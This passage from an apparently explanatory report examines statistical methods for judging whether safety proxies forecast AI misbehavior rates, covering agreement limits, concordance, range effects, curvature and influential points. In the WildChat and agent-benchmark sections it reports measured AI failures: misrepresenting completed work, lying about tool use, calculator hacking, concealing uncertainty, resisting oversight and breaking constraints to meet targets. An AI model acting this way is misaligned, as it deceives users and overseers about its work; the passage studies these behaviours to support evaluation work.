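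mean squared error = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (sₓ − s_y)² + 2·sₓ·s_y·(1 − r)

In the invented panel, the mean squared error is 0.254 in squared log10 units. The gap between the averages contributes 0.232, the difference in spread contributes less than 0.001, and the only part that depends on the correlation, r, contributes 0.021. So about 91 percent of the squared error comes from a bias that does not affect r.

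Economists often use a similar split by Mincer and Zarnowitz from 1969, which *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) describes as a mean component, a slope component and a residual component. In the same notation,

mean squared error = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (sₓ − r·s_y)² + (1 − r²)·s_y²

The residual component is the in-sample error from the start of this section. A least-squares fit would remove the mean and slope components. Here the fit would cut the typical miss from a factor of 3.2 to a factor of 1.4, nearly all of it by multiplying every forecast by about three. This split can help a developer decide whether to repair a proxy or replace it. If the mean component dominates and the bias is stable, the proxy is easy to repair. If most of the error is in the residual component, no straight-line conversion will help.

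### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman wanted a measure that would tell a doctor whether a new instrument could replace an old one. They considered correlation useless for this, since two instruments designed to measure the same thing are almost bound to correlate. Their alternative works with the difference between the two readings for each person. The average difference, d, estimates the bias. With sᵈ for the standard deviation of the differences, about 95 percent of them should fall between

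d − 2sᵈ and d + 2sᵈ

Bland and Altman named these two values the limits of agreement. In their main example, 17 people blew into a large and a small peak flow meter, and the correlation between the readings was 0.94. The average difference was only −2.1 liters per minute, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8, so the limits were −79.7 and 75.5. Most readings were between 250 and 650, and they judged discrepancies of up to 80 unacceptable for clinical use. When they compared two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood, the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, which they considered close enough.

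For incident rates, a ratio is usually more informative than a difference, so the method uses logarithms. In the invented panel of five models, the logarithm of outcome over forecast averages 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.165. The limits are 0.15 and 0.81, which convert back to ratios of 1.4 and 6.5. If the forecast for the next model is 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, the developer should expect between 14 and 65, a range that can't be worked out from a correlation of 0.95 alone.

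Five models are too few to estimate these limits precisely. Bland and Altman's formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the upper limit that runs from a factor of 2.9 to about 15. The method also assumes that the bias and scatter are the same at low and high rates, and that the differences are roughly normally distributed. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, lists those assumptions and finds that 85 percent of agreement studies used the method. To check these assumptions, Bland and Altman recommend plotting each difference against the average of the two readings.

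They don't specify how narrow the limits should be, because that depends on how people will use the measurement, but they advise deciding in advance. For example, a developer could decide before a release that an error of up to a factor of three either way is tolerable for planning a response team. The invented proxy would fail as it stands. If the developer first tripled its forecasts, the limits would be about 0.5 and 2.2 and the proxy would pass, but only if the bias persists in the next model.

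### Lin's concordance coefficient

Developers who want a single number between −1 and 1 can use the concordance coefficient, which Lin introduced in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). Unlike r, which accepts any straight line, Lin's coefficient measures how close the points lie to the line on which forecast and outcome are equal:

concordance = 2·r·sₓ·s_y / [sₓ² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

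Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square*, explain the concordance correlation coefficient as r multiplied by a penalty factor. This factor is 1 if forecasts and outcomes have the same average and spread, and smaller otherwise. In the panel of five models, r is 0.95 and the penalty factor is 0.65, so the concordance is 0.62. Tripling every forecast would raise the concordance to 0.95 and leave r unchanged.

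Concordance falls when forecasts are biased, so it is a better guide than r for forecasts that a developer will use without conversion. But it does not measure error, so a developer who cares about the size of the misses should measure them directly. Pandit and Schuller prove that a forecast with a lower squared error can have a lower concordance. Suppose three models have 10, 20 and 30 incidents. One proxy forecasts 16, 20 and 24, missing by 6, 0 and 6. Another forecasts 3, 20 and 37, missing by 7, 0 and 7. The first proxy has smaller misses but a concordance of 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the second, because the formula penalizes forecasts that vary too little more than forecasts that vary too much.

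### The range of the panel

Correlation also depends on how different the models in the panel are. Suppose a proxy predicts the logarithm of the incident rate along a line with slope 1, and the outcomes scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 0.3 log10 units, a factor of two. If p is the standard deviation of the proxy scores, then

r = p / √(p² + 0.3²)

| Standard deviation of proxy scores | Pearson correlation | Typical miss using the proxy | Typical miss using the average outcome |
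|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

The proxy is equally accurate in all three panels, but its correlation falls from excellent to poor. Concordance has the same weakness, falling from 0.96 to 0.67 and then to 0.18.

Correlation can mislead in both directions. A developer could raise a proxy's correlation by adding a few old, very unsafe models to the panel, without forecasting the next release any better. If a developer's models become more alike, the correlation will drop, and the developer may discard a proxy that still predicts just as well.

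Published studies have made this mistake. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 adults with diabetes, in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The researchers split the patients by body mass index, found a weak or missing correlation in the middle group, and concluded that measuring waists was especially important for those patients. Bland and Altman repeated the exercise with data from a different group of people and found a correlation of 0.82 overall, but lower correlations in each of four slices. Narrowing the range of one variable reduces r but, apart from random variation, does not change the fitted line.

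A low correlation in a narrow panel is still informative. In the last row of the table, the proxy's typical error is 0.30, barely better than the 0.32 the developer would get by predicting the average. The proxy is accurate enough to forecast the rate to within a factor of two, but it is almost no help in deciding which of these similar models is safer. The correlation of 0.32 fairly summarizes how useful the proxy is for that decision, but not how useful it is for forecasting.

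### Pooling unlike groups

A wide range often comes from combining groups that differ for reasons unrelated to the comparison being made. For example, three models might be tested on two kinds of misbehavior, one rare and one common. For the rare kind, the proxy values are 1, 2 and 3, and the outcomes are 3, 2 and 1. For the common kind, the proxy values are 101, 102 and 103, and the outcomes are 103, 102 and 101. Over all six points r is above 0.999, but only because one kind of misbehavior is more common than the other. Within each kind r is −1, so the proxy ranks the models in exactly the wrong order.

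Something similar happens with real benchmarks. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) studied a public leaderboard of open language models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, had a rank correlation of about 0.5. In a subset of 188 mostly well-known models, it was −0.64. Model size explains part of the difference, because larger models tend to do better on everything, so a population with many sizes shows a positive correlation. Adjusting for size lowered the full leaderboard's correlation to 0.32 but barely changed the subset's, which suggests that the selection of models or differences in their training also play a role. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds a milder size effect. Removing the part of each score that model size predicts lowered the average rank correlation between the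 subtasks of a reasoning benchmark from 0.64 to 0.48.

Bland and Altman see no point in looking at slices of one variable when the overall relation is clear. Splitting a panel by developer or by kind of misbehavior is different, because each group may have its own line. They also warned, in a 1994 note that Switzerland Omics' *Stats Correlation, regression and repeated data* summarizes, against mixing several observations per person and then calculating r as if they came from a simple sample. Panels of AI models often have this structure, because each model contributes one observation for each kind of misbehavior.

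The danger is greatest when the groups differ by large and familiar amounts. Williams and colleagues list how often two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, misbehaved in twenty categories. On a log scale, GPT-5.2's rates, which include no measurement of GPT-5.4, correlate at 0.87 with GPT-5.4's. The correlation is high because both models fabricate facts far more often than they produce extremist content. A new proxy that reached 0.87 on such a pooled panel might give the developer no new information.

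### OpenAI's WildChat study

OpenAI has tested a public proxy on a pooled panel of this kind and also reported how it did within categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) examined whether outside researchers could estimate production rates without private data. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to the release of their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

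Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had five newer OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new final reply to each. GPT-5, one of the five, then checked every reply for 19 kinds of disallowed content and misaligned behavior. They used the WildChat rates directly as forecasts and compared them with production rates of the same behaviors, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 real conversations per model.

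The rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and the correlation between forecasts and production rates was 0.65. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.2, close to the slope of 1 that proportional forecasts would have. 95 percent of forecasts came within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the production rate, which is a factor of 11, so a forecast of 10 incidents per 100,000 replies would be compatible with a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The paper describes WildChat as "a loose but useful proxy", which seems right. It can be used to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect whether a rate has doubled.

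Some of the looseness is unavoidable because, as Bland and Altman point out, two methods can't agree with each other better than each agrees with itself when repeated. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations will contain no incidents more than a third of the time. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a behavior has to occur in about 3 in 100,000 conversations for a sample of that size to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case.

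They ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by production rate. The average Spearman correlation over 18 categories was 0.57, and a permutation test put the probability of such a result by chance at about 1 in 50,000. Two rankings of five models that differ only by swapping first and third place have a correlation of 0.6, so the typical agreement was about that good. This is better evidence than the pooled 0.65 about which model is safer, because differences between categories can't inflate it. In a related test with three models, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

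GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web search tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. It did this about as often on WildChat as in actual use, even though the WildChat conversations predate the habit.

Other behaviors that involve tools were much harder to predict. Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps: misrepresenting completed work, promising to work in the background, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. A few very large errors probably account for most of that figure. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so the errors in the six categories must average at least 37, yet 95 percent of all forecasts came within a factor of 11. They also report an average error of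 only 3.6 for the eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so that average presumably gives less weight to extremes. The pooled correlation hides the gap, whatever its exact size. The production data came from ChatGPT, where few conversations involve agents, and forecasts based on WildChat would probably be worse for a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex.

Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues, using only three models, found a similar increase, from 2.5 to 3.1, but it was not statistically significant. They also found that the average error was 2.44 when the prompts came from WildChat and 1.75 when they came from recent private conversations.

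Finally, Sheahan and Carroll compared models from four companies. No company can see the others' production data, so this part compares two proxies with each other, not with deployment outcomes. They collected replies from 15 models to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could also find scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that generates long artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception or resisting oversight. The two proxies' rankings of these 11 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.973 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs.

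Such close agreement is surprising, because most WildChat conversations are short and ordinary. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. WildChat may measure a general tendency toward safe behavior that also governs how models act when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case a developer could learn little from the agreement about rare and dangerous behavior. They also caution that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models, although replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order.

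The range of release dates in the panel may also be part of the explanation. Both measurements show models improving over time, and two proxies that only tracked release date would rank the models in the same order. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would reduce that effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to split Petri's scores into serious and ordinary failures and check which WildChat predicts.

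## Curved relations and models beyond the observed range

A line can fit past models fairly well and still be badly wrong about a model whose proxy score lies outside their range. In Anscombe's set II, eleven models with scores from 4 to 14 follow a parabola almost exactly. If the next model scored 19, the fitted straight line would forecast 3 + 0.5 × 19 = 12.5 incidents per 100,000 replies. The parabola would forecast 12.5 − 0.1266 × (10² − 10) = 1.1. A developer couldn't tell from the correlation of 0.816 that these forecasts differ by a factor of eleven. The parabola fits the past models far better, but its forecast at 19 isn't trustworthy either, since at 20 it forecasts a negative number of incidents.

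### Why the relation curves

Part of the reason is that misbehavior rates and benchmark scores can't go below 0 percent or above 100 percent, so a steady trend in either has to flatten as it approaches a limit. A score that rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent over three releases, for example, can't rise another 20 points at the fourth.

Benchmarks also saturate, with strong models bunched near the top score. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found this with HellaSwag, a test of common sense. They found the opposite problem with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on which weak models scored no better than chance. When most models in a panel have nearly the same proxy score, the panel can resemble Anscombe's set IV, in which all points but one share the same x-value.

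Other failures appear only above a certain level of ability. If a harmful task has ten steps and a model completes each one independently with probability p, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases that from 0.1 to 2.8 percent, but raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 increases it to 35 percent. Scores on a proxy that tested single steps would rise steadily while the harm stayed close to zero and then rose sharply.

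### A threshold in a panel of eight models

In this invented panel, the outcome is again incidents per 100,000 replies. The last row gives the forecast from a straight line fitted to all models with lower proxy scores.

| Proxy score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Forecast | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

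Before the eighth release, the developer has seven models whose scores and incident counts have a correlation of 0.70. The line fitted to them predicts 3.3 incidents for the eighth model, which scores 80, but the actual count is 20. The correlation is still 0.70 with the eighth model included, so someone who tracked only the correlation would not notice that the forecast was wrong.

The Spearman rank correlation even improves, from 0.80 to 0.87, because the model with the highest score also had the most incidents. Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the incident counts, so it would be 0.87 whether that model had 6 incidents or 6,000.

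### Logarithms and logits

Rates that grow by a constant factor form a curve, but their logarithms form a straight line. Incidents rise fivefold from the sixth model to the seventh, from 1 to 5, so a line through the logarithms of those two outcomes forecasts 25 for the eighth. That is much closer to the actual 20 than the earlier forecast of 3.3. But the line uses only two of the seven models and passes exactly through both, so it provides no estimate of its own error.

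The five ignored models have no incidents, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Analysts often get around this by adding a small constant to every outcome, but that doesn't work here because no straight line can follow five level points and then a steep climb. Whether the constant is 1, 0.1 or 0.01, a line fitted to the logarithms of all seven outcomes forecasts between 2.5 and 2.7 incidents, even fewer than the ordinary line.

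The constant also determines which differences matter most near zero. With a constant of 1, going from 0 to 1 incident covers 0.30 log10 units, less than the 0.48 between 1 and 5. With a constant of 0.01, going from 0 to 1 covers 2.0 units, and going from 1 to 5 covers only 0.7. The fitted line then depends mostly on which models happened to have no incidents in the sample. A log scale also makes chance differences between small counts look larger. One and three incidents are as far apart on a log scale as 1,000 and 3,000, although the first difference could easily be luck.

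Williams and colleagues fitted their lines on log scales and judged the forecasts by multiplicative error, the larger of forecast and outcome divided by the smaller. A forecast of half the true rate therefore counts as badly as a forecast of double. This is probably the most sensible measure for rates that range from a few per million to several percent, but it is undefined when the forecast or the outcome is zero.

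For quantities with a ceiling as well as a floor, the usual choice is the logit:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The logit of a proportion p, log(p/(1 − p)), stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. If three successive releases score 50, 70 and 90 percent, a straight line fitted to the scores forecasts 110 percent for the fourth, while one fitted to their logits forecasts 96 percent. Converted back to percentages, the line fitted to the logits becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. For rare incidents, 1 − p is almost 1, so the logit is practically the same as the logarithm of p and is also undefined at zero. The logit is undefined at 100 percent too, and small differences in score near that limit change it a lot. Going from 98 to 99 percent, a single answer on a benchmark of 100 questions, changes the logit by 0.70, more than going from 50 to 60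 percent does.

A relation can be curved even when both axes use a log scale. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) studies how the effort needed to keep a model at a fixed level of safety grows with its capability, N. He proves that if this effort is a sum of several power laws, fits on small models underestimate how steeply it grows in large ones. For example, if the effort is N^0.2 + 0.01 × N^1.2, it is 1.01 at N = 1 and 1.74 at N = 10. Extending a straight log-log line through those points gives about 9 at N = 10,000. The true value is 637, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, which makes up less than 10% of the effort at the two fitted points.

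### Looking for curvature before a release

A developer can often detect the wrong shape by plotting the residuals against the proxy. For the first seven models in the threshold panel, the residuals are 1.0, 0.4, −0.3, −0.9, −1.5, −1.1 and 2.3. They form a U, the reverse of the arch in set II, which suggests that the relation bends upward and that a forecast for a higher score will be too low.

Leave-one-out validation understates the problem, with a root-mean-square error of 2.0 on the seven models compared with a miss of 16.7 on the eighth. For five of the seven, the remaining models lie on both sides of the one left out, so the line only has to interpolate. The developer needs to know how well it extrapolates to more capable models, and can test this by holding out the most capable models and forecasting them from the weaker ones, as in the last row of the table. By the time of the eighth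 release, the developer could have seen that these forecasts were 1.0 too low for the sixth model and 4.3 too low for the seventh.

The same check works on set II. The eight models with the lowest scores have a correlation of 0.96, but the line fitted to them misses the next three models by 1.9, 3.2 and 4.7 incidents, all in the same direction. The root-mean-square error on those three is 3.4, compared with 1.5 for leave-one-out on the full set.

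After five releases in the threshold panel, the line had correctly forecast zero incidents every time. The developer could not have foreseen the risk from later models using this check or any other statistic computed from those five pairs.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a version of this test on a law that predicts how training improves small language models. The models come in four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and the test leaves out all runs of one size at a time. The paper treats the error on the largest size as the best estimate of extrapolation error, and says to expect errors at least that big for larger models. This rule seems sensible for safety proxies too.

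The top of the range isn't always the hardest part to predict. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fits a law for how much language models of six sizes gain from retrieval. When the largest size was left out of the fit, the mean error in predicting it was 5.3 percent, the lowest of the six. For the smallest it was 33.4 percent, partly because small models gained so much from retrieval. Errors tend to be large wherever the relation is steep and data are missing. For misbehavior that requires ability, that is likely to be at the top of the range.

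### Forecasts of benchmark performance

Researchers have mostly tested such extrapolation on capability, usually measured as benchmark accuracy, and seldom on harm. Capability is easier to study because many models are public and anyone can measure the outcome.

Some quantities extrapolate well. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a curve to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training data, of models trained on particle collisions. The curve predicted the loss of five new models to within one percent, though they were trained with up to 113 times more computation than any model used in the fit. Accuracy on a particular task is harder to forecast.

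In 2024, Ruan and colleagues showed that forecasting beyond the observed range can work. They reduced the scores of 77 open models on eight standard benchmarks to three numbers per model, which kept about 97 percent of the variation, and fitted a line from those numbers to the logit of performance on a harder task. They usually fitted the line on 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama-2 7B, a small model from Meta, and tested the forecasts on 30 models trained with more. The tasks included several that other researchers had called emergent because small models failed them and large ones did not. On these tasks, forecasts from benchmark scores had clearly smaller held-out errors than forecasts from training computation.

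Ruan and colleagues also published their formulas in advance and tested them four months later on 20 newer models. Most of the forecasts were reasonably accurate, though those for mathematics problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off. They also tried extrapolating from training computation within a single family of models. For both families they tried, this worked on one task and failed on another. The models are old now, but the design of the test on newer models is close to what a safety team needs, because the new model's proxy scores are known and only the outcome has to be forecast.

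In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to loss. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, it got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend. The 39 percent measures how often a simple curve fit the tasks and isn't a held-out error, so it can't be converted into a rate of failed forecasts.

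Lourie and colleagues also found that a published relation may not hold for another group's models. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one group's models showed a clean trend and another's went up and down, although the groups had used some of the same training data. Their versions of the test differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, appeared to have no trend in one set of models only because their losses covered a narrow range. Lourie and colleagues conclude that each investigator should check the relation with plots and regression diagnostics. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that loss tracks capability well as long as the training data stay the same.

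In 2026, Patel and colleagues gave an especially clear example of a good fit followed by a bad forecast. They used early checkpoints of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. On HellaSwag, the curves based on loss, computation and their own proxy all had an R² above 0.9 in the fitted range. At the end of training, the loss curve was off by 9.4 percentage points, the computation curve by 10.5 and the proxy curve by 0.3.

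| Benchmark | Error using the proxy | Error using loss | Error using computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy had the smallest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues describe it as comparable to the others on the rest, but this is too favorable for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. Each figure is the error of a single forecast for one checkpoint of one model, so an error of 0.0 may just be luck.

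Forecasts fitted only to models that score near zero can be wrong by most of the scale. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which scored near zero on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted nearly 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12 percent. Flat and steep curves fit two near-zero scores equally well, so those scores barely constrain the forecast.

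Their remedy is to make the test easier in steps. They give each model part of a worked solution, measure accuracy at eleven levels of help, and fit one surface to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, H is the amount of help, and σ is the standard sigmoid. A is the ceiling and L is the lower end of the sigmoid. The floor F keeps predicted accuracy flat until the sigmoid rises above it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. Using the same two Qwen2.5 models, this method's forecast was off by 3.0 points instead of 88.2.

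Across families and benchmarks, the hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3, and they gave the better forecast for the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. Those comparisons excluded families in which every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary sigmoid has more informative data to fit. Noise also limited the accuracy of the forecasts. In the experiment with the most closely spaced model sizes, the average error was 3.3 points when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over repeated training runs, and 10.2 when they used one run per size.

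The paper did not test hints on safety evaluations, though it describes the idea as promising. A safety team could give weak models a partly completed harmful task and measure how often they finish it. This would produce nonzero scores for models too weak to complete the whole task, but the team would still have to show that more help has the same effect as more ability on that task.

Time can shift a relation even inside the observed range. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted sigmoids to thousands of open models. Each curve was meant to lie above 98 percent of the models with a given amount of training computation. They fitted the curves on one period and tested them on the next, within the range of computation that both periods shared. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed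 within two points of the target. A curve that was much too high would also pass this test, because it could cover at most 100 percent of models. However, pinball loss, which penalizes such curves, was also stable on those four benchmarks. On the hardest mathematics problems, newer models beat the old curve at the same computation. A line fitted between a safety proxy and production rates could become outdated in the same way when training methods change.

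### Forecasts of harm

The few tests on harm give mixed results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a statistical method that extrapolates the risk of rare harmful behavior to deployments with up to a thousand times more queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested such forecasts on eleven open models, using 44 toxic WildChat prompts at a time to estimate the worst case in larger deployments. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment size. The worst underestimate was by a factor of 5 for one Gemma 3 model and 246 for the largest. Both results concern forecasts for more queries to the same model, which should be easier than forecasts for a more capable one.

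Canale's pilot study compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The effort needed to keep them truthful hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the data were insufficient to tell whether the effort grew more slowly than capability or at the same rate.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran the test closest to a developer's problem. They tried to predict whether training a model on a given data set would make it significantly more prone to one of 16 failures, such as deception. They fitted their forecasting rule on 12 weaker models and tested it on the 5 most capable, using new data sets. They chose a simple rule, a logistic regression with four inputs, because more flexible rules fitted the weaker models too closely and did worse on the stronger ones.

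Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it did not, the rule assigned the first a higher probability 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. The result was about the same when Chen and colleagues held out models at random, so in this case the step up in capability barely worsened the predictions. The five test models, which include GPT-4.1, are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

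The results also include a real example of good ranking with poor forecasts. Given the same four inputs as the regression, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, at 78.5 percent. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. About 22 percent of the cases were failures, and forecasting 22 percent for every case would have scored about 0.17, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

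Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions, so the outcome in this study is itself a proxy. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious training examples, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to those questions. In Petri's long simulated conversations, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

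## Few models, related models and influential points

Developers usually have few past models to learn from, and many of those are versions of one another. Both facts make a correlation less reliable than it looks, as does a single model that lies far from the rest, like the seventh in the opening example.

### How far one model can move the line

Leverage, h, measures how far a model's proxy score lies from the others. The seventh model has a leverage of 0.98 on proxy A and 0.81 on proxy B. The leverages in a panel add up to p, the number of fitted parameters, which is 2 for a straight line, so the average among seven models is 2/7, or 0.29. Penn State's online statistics lesson *Influential Points* describes two common rules for flagging a point. Its leverage must be more than three times the average, or more than twice the average if the point is also isolated. The seventh model exceeds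 the higher cut-off of 0.86 on proxy A, but only the lower one of 0.57 on proxy B. In a panel of six or fewer models, no model can exceed the higher cut-off, because three times the average is at least 1 and leverage cannot be greater than 1.

High leverage does no harm if the point agrees with the others. In a Penn State example, 20 points lie along a line with a slope of 5.12. Adding a distant point close to that line changes the slope only to 4.93. Adding a distant point far below the line reduces the slope to 3.32 and R² from 97 to 55 percent. The second point is influential, meaning that removing it changes the fit substantially.

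The standard measure of influence comes from Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*. It combines a model's leverage with its residual, e:

Dᵢ = eᵢ² / (p × MSE) × hᵢ / (1 − hᵢ)²

Here MSE is the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p. *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture notes, shows that Cook's distance for model i is the sum of the squared changes in all the fitted values after removing that model and refitting the line, divided by p × MSE.

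| The seventh model | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Residual | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Leave-one-out error | 11.3 | 6.0 |
| Cook's distance | 80 | 10.8 |
| Correlation with the seventh model | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Correlation without it | −0.33 | 1.00 |

Penn State considers a Cook's distance above 0.5 worth investigating and one above 1 probably influential. The seventh model is far above both thresholds on both proxies. Cook compared the distance with confidence regions for the slope and intercept. He wanted the estimates to stay well within the 10 percent region when any one model was removed, which for seven models means a distance below about 0.11. Removing the seventh model moves the estimates to the edge of the 98.5 percent region for proxy B and the 99.98 percent region for proxy A.

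Statistics software sometimes uses a simpler measure. SYSTAT, for example, reports how much r changes when one observation is left out, according to UNC's *Soci709 (formerly 209) Module 10*. The change is 1.30 for proxy A and 0.05 for proxy B. The seventh model changes B's line a great deal, but the evidence that B is related to the outcome at all doesn't depend on that model.

### When to correct, remove or keep a model

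The developer should first check whether the influential model's numbers are right. An outcome of 10 could come from a logging fault, a new classifier that counts more replies as misbehavior, or a rate entered in the wrong units. Penn State advises correcting such errors where possible. It also allows deleting a point if a procedural mistake invalidated the measurement, or if the point doesn't belong to the population under study. Carnegie Mellon gives the example of a cancer trial that turns out to include burn patients. A safety team might similarly remove a model sold only to security researchers from a panel of consumer chatbots.

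If the seventh model's numbers are right and it belongs in the panel, it is probably the most informative case the developer has. It is the only model that misbehaved often, and the main reason to forecast is to avoid another release like it. Without it, the panel contains only rates of 1 and 2, so the developer can't tell what proxy score to expect before a bad release.

Cook's own example used data on American employment from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 had the largest Cook's distance, although it had neither the largest residual (adjusted for leverage) nor the highest leverage. Cook pointed out that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. An analyst who dropped that year to improve the fit would have lost a clue that something outside the model's six predictors mattered.

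Penn State also suggests using the line only over a narrower range and stating that range clearly. The developer could use y = x − 1 for models that score 2 or 3 on proxy B and make no forecast for higher scores. This is honest, but it leaves out the models that most need a forecast. If it isn't clear what to do, Penn State recommends reporting the analysis both with and without the point.

When few models are tested, a single model can account for most of a correlation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on four agent benchmarks, including AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes, and ODCV-Bench measures how often an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints to meet a performance target. Across the eleven models with scores on both, the Pearson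 correlation is 0.76, but it falls to 0.09 when xAI's Grok 4.20 is excluded.

Grok 4.20 has a leverage of 0.94 and a Cook's distance of 3.3, but nothing suggests an error. It scored 0.74 on AgentHarm, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.84, while no other model scored above 0.20. Deleting it would hide the clearest result, that the same model did worst on both benchmarks. Reporting only 0.76 would suggest that the benchmarks also agree about the other ten models. These data don't show whether they do, because those ten differ so little on AgentHarm, with 50 tasks each, that chance may explain much of their order.

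### What seven models can establish

Even without an influential point, a correlation from a small panel is imprecise. The usual 95 percent interval starts from the fact that the sampling error of r is roughly (1 − r²)/√n, so it shrinks as r approaches 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher's transformation removes that dependence:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The slope of this function is 1/(1 − r²), which cancels the first factor. The error of z is therefore about 1/√(n − 3) for every correlation. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With seven models the error is 1/√4 = 0.5, so the interval for z is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or 0.12 to 2.08. Converting this back to correlations gives an interval of 0.12 to 0.97.

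The last column of this table converts each interval for r into a range for the typical miss, using √(1 − r²).

| Number of models | 95% interval when r = 0.8 | Typical miss, as a share of the outcomes' standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.70 to 0.996 | 9% to 100% |
| 7 | 0.12 to 0.97 | 25% to 99% |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 40% to 83% |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 47% to 74% |

With seven models, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a proxy that removes three quarters of the error and with one that removes almost none. Williams and colleagues had only three models for each of their lines, and with three models the formula divides by zero and gives no interval.

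The interval also assumes that the models are a random sample and that the proxy and outcome are jointly normally distributed. Proxy A badly violates the second assumption. Its interval of 0.80 to 0.996 would reassure most readers, but the correlation among the first six models is −0.33. A developer should therefore check for influential points before calculating an interval.

### The best of twenty worthless proxies

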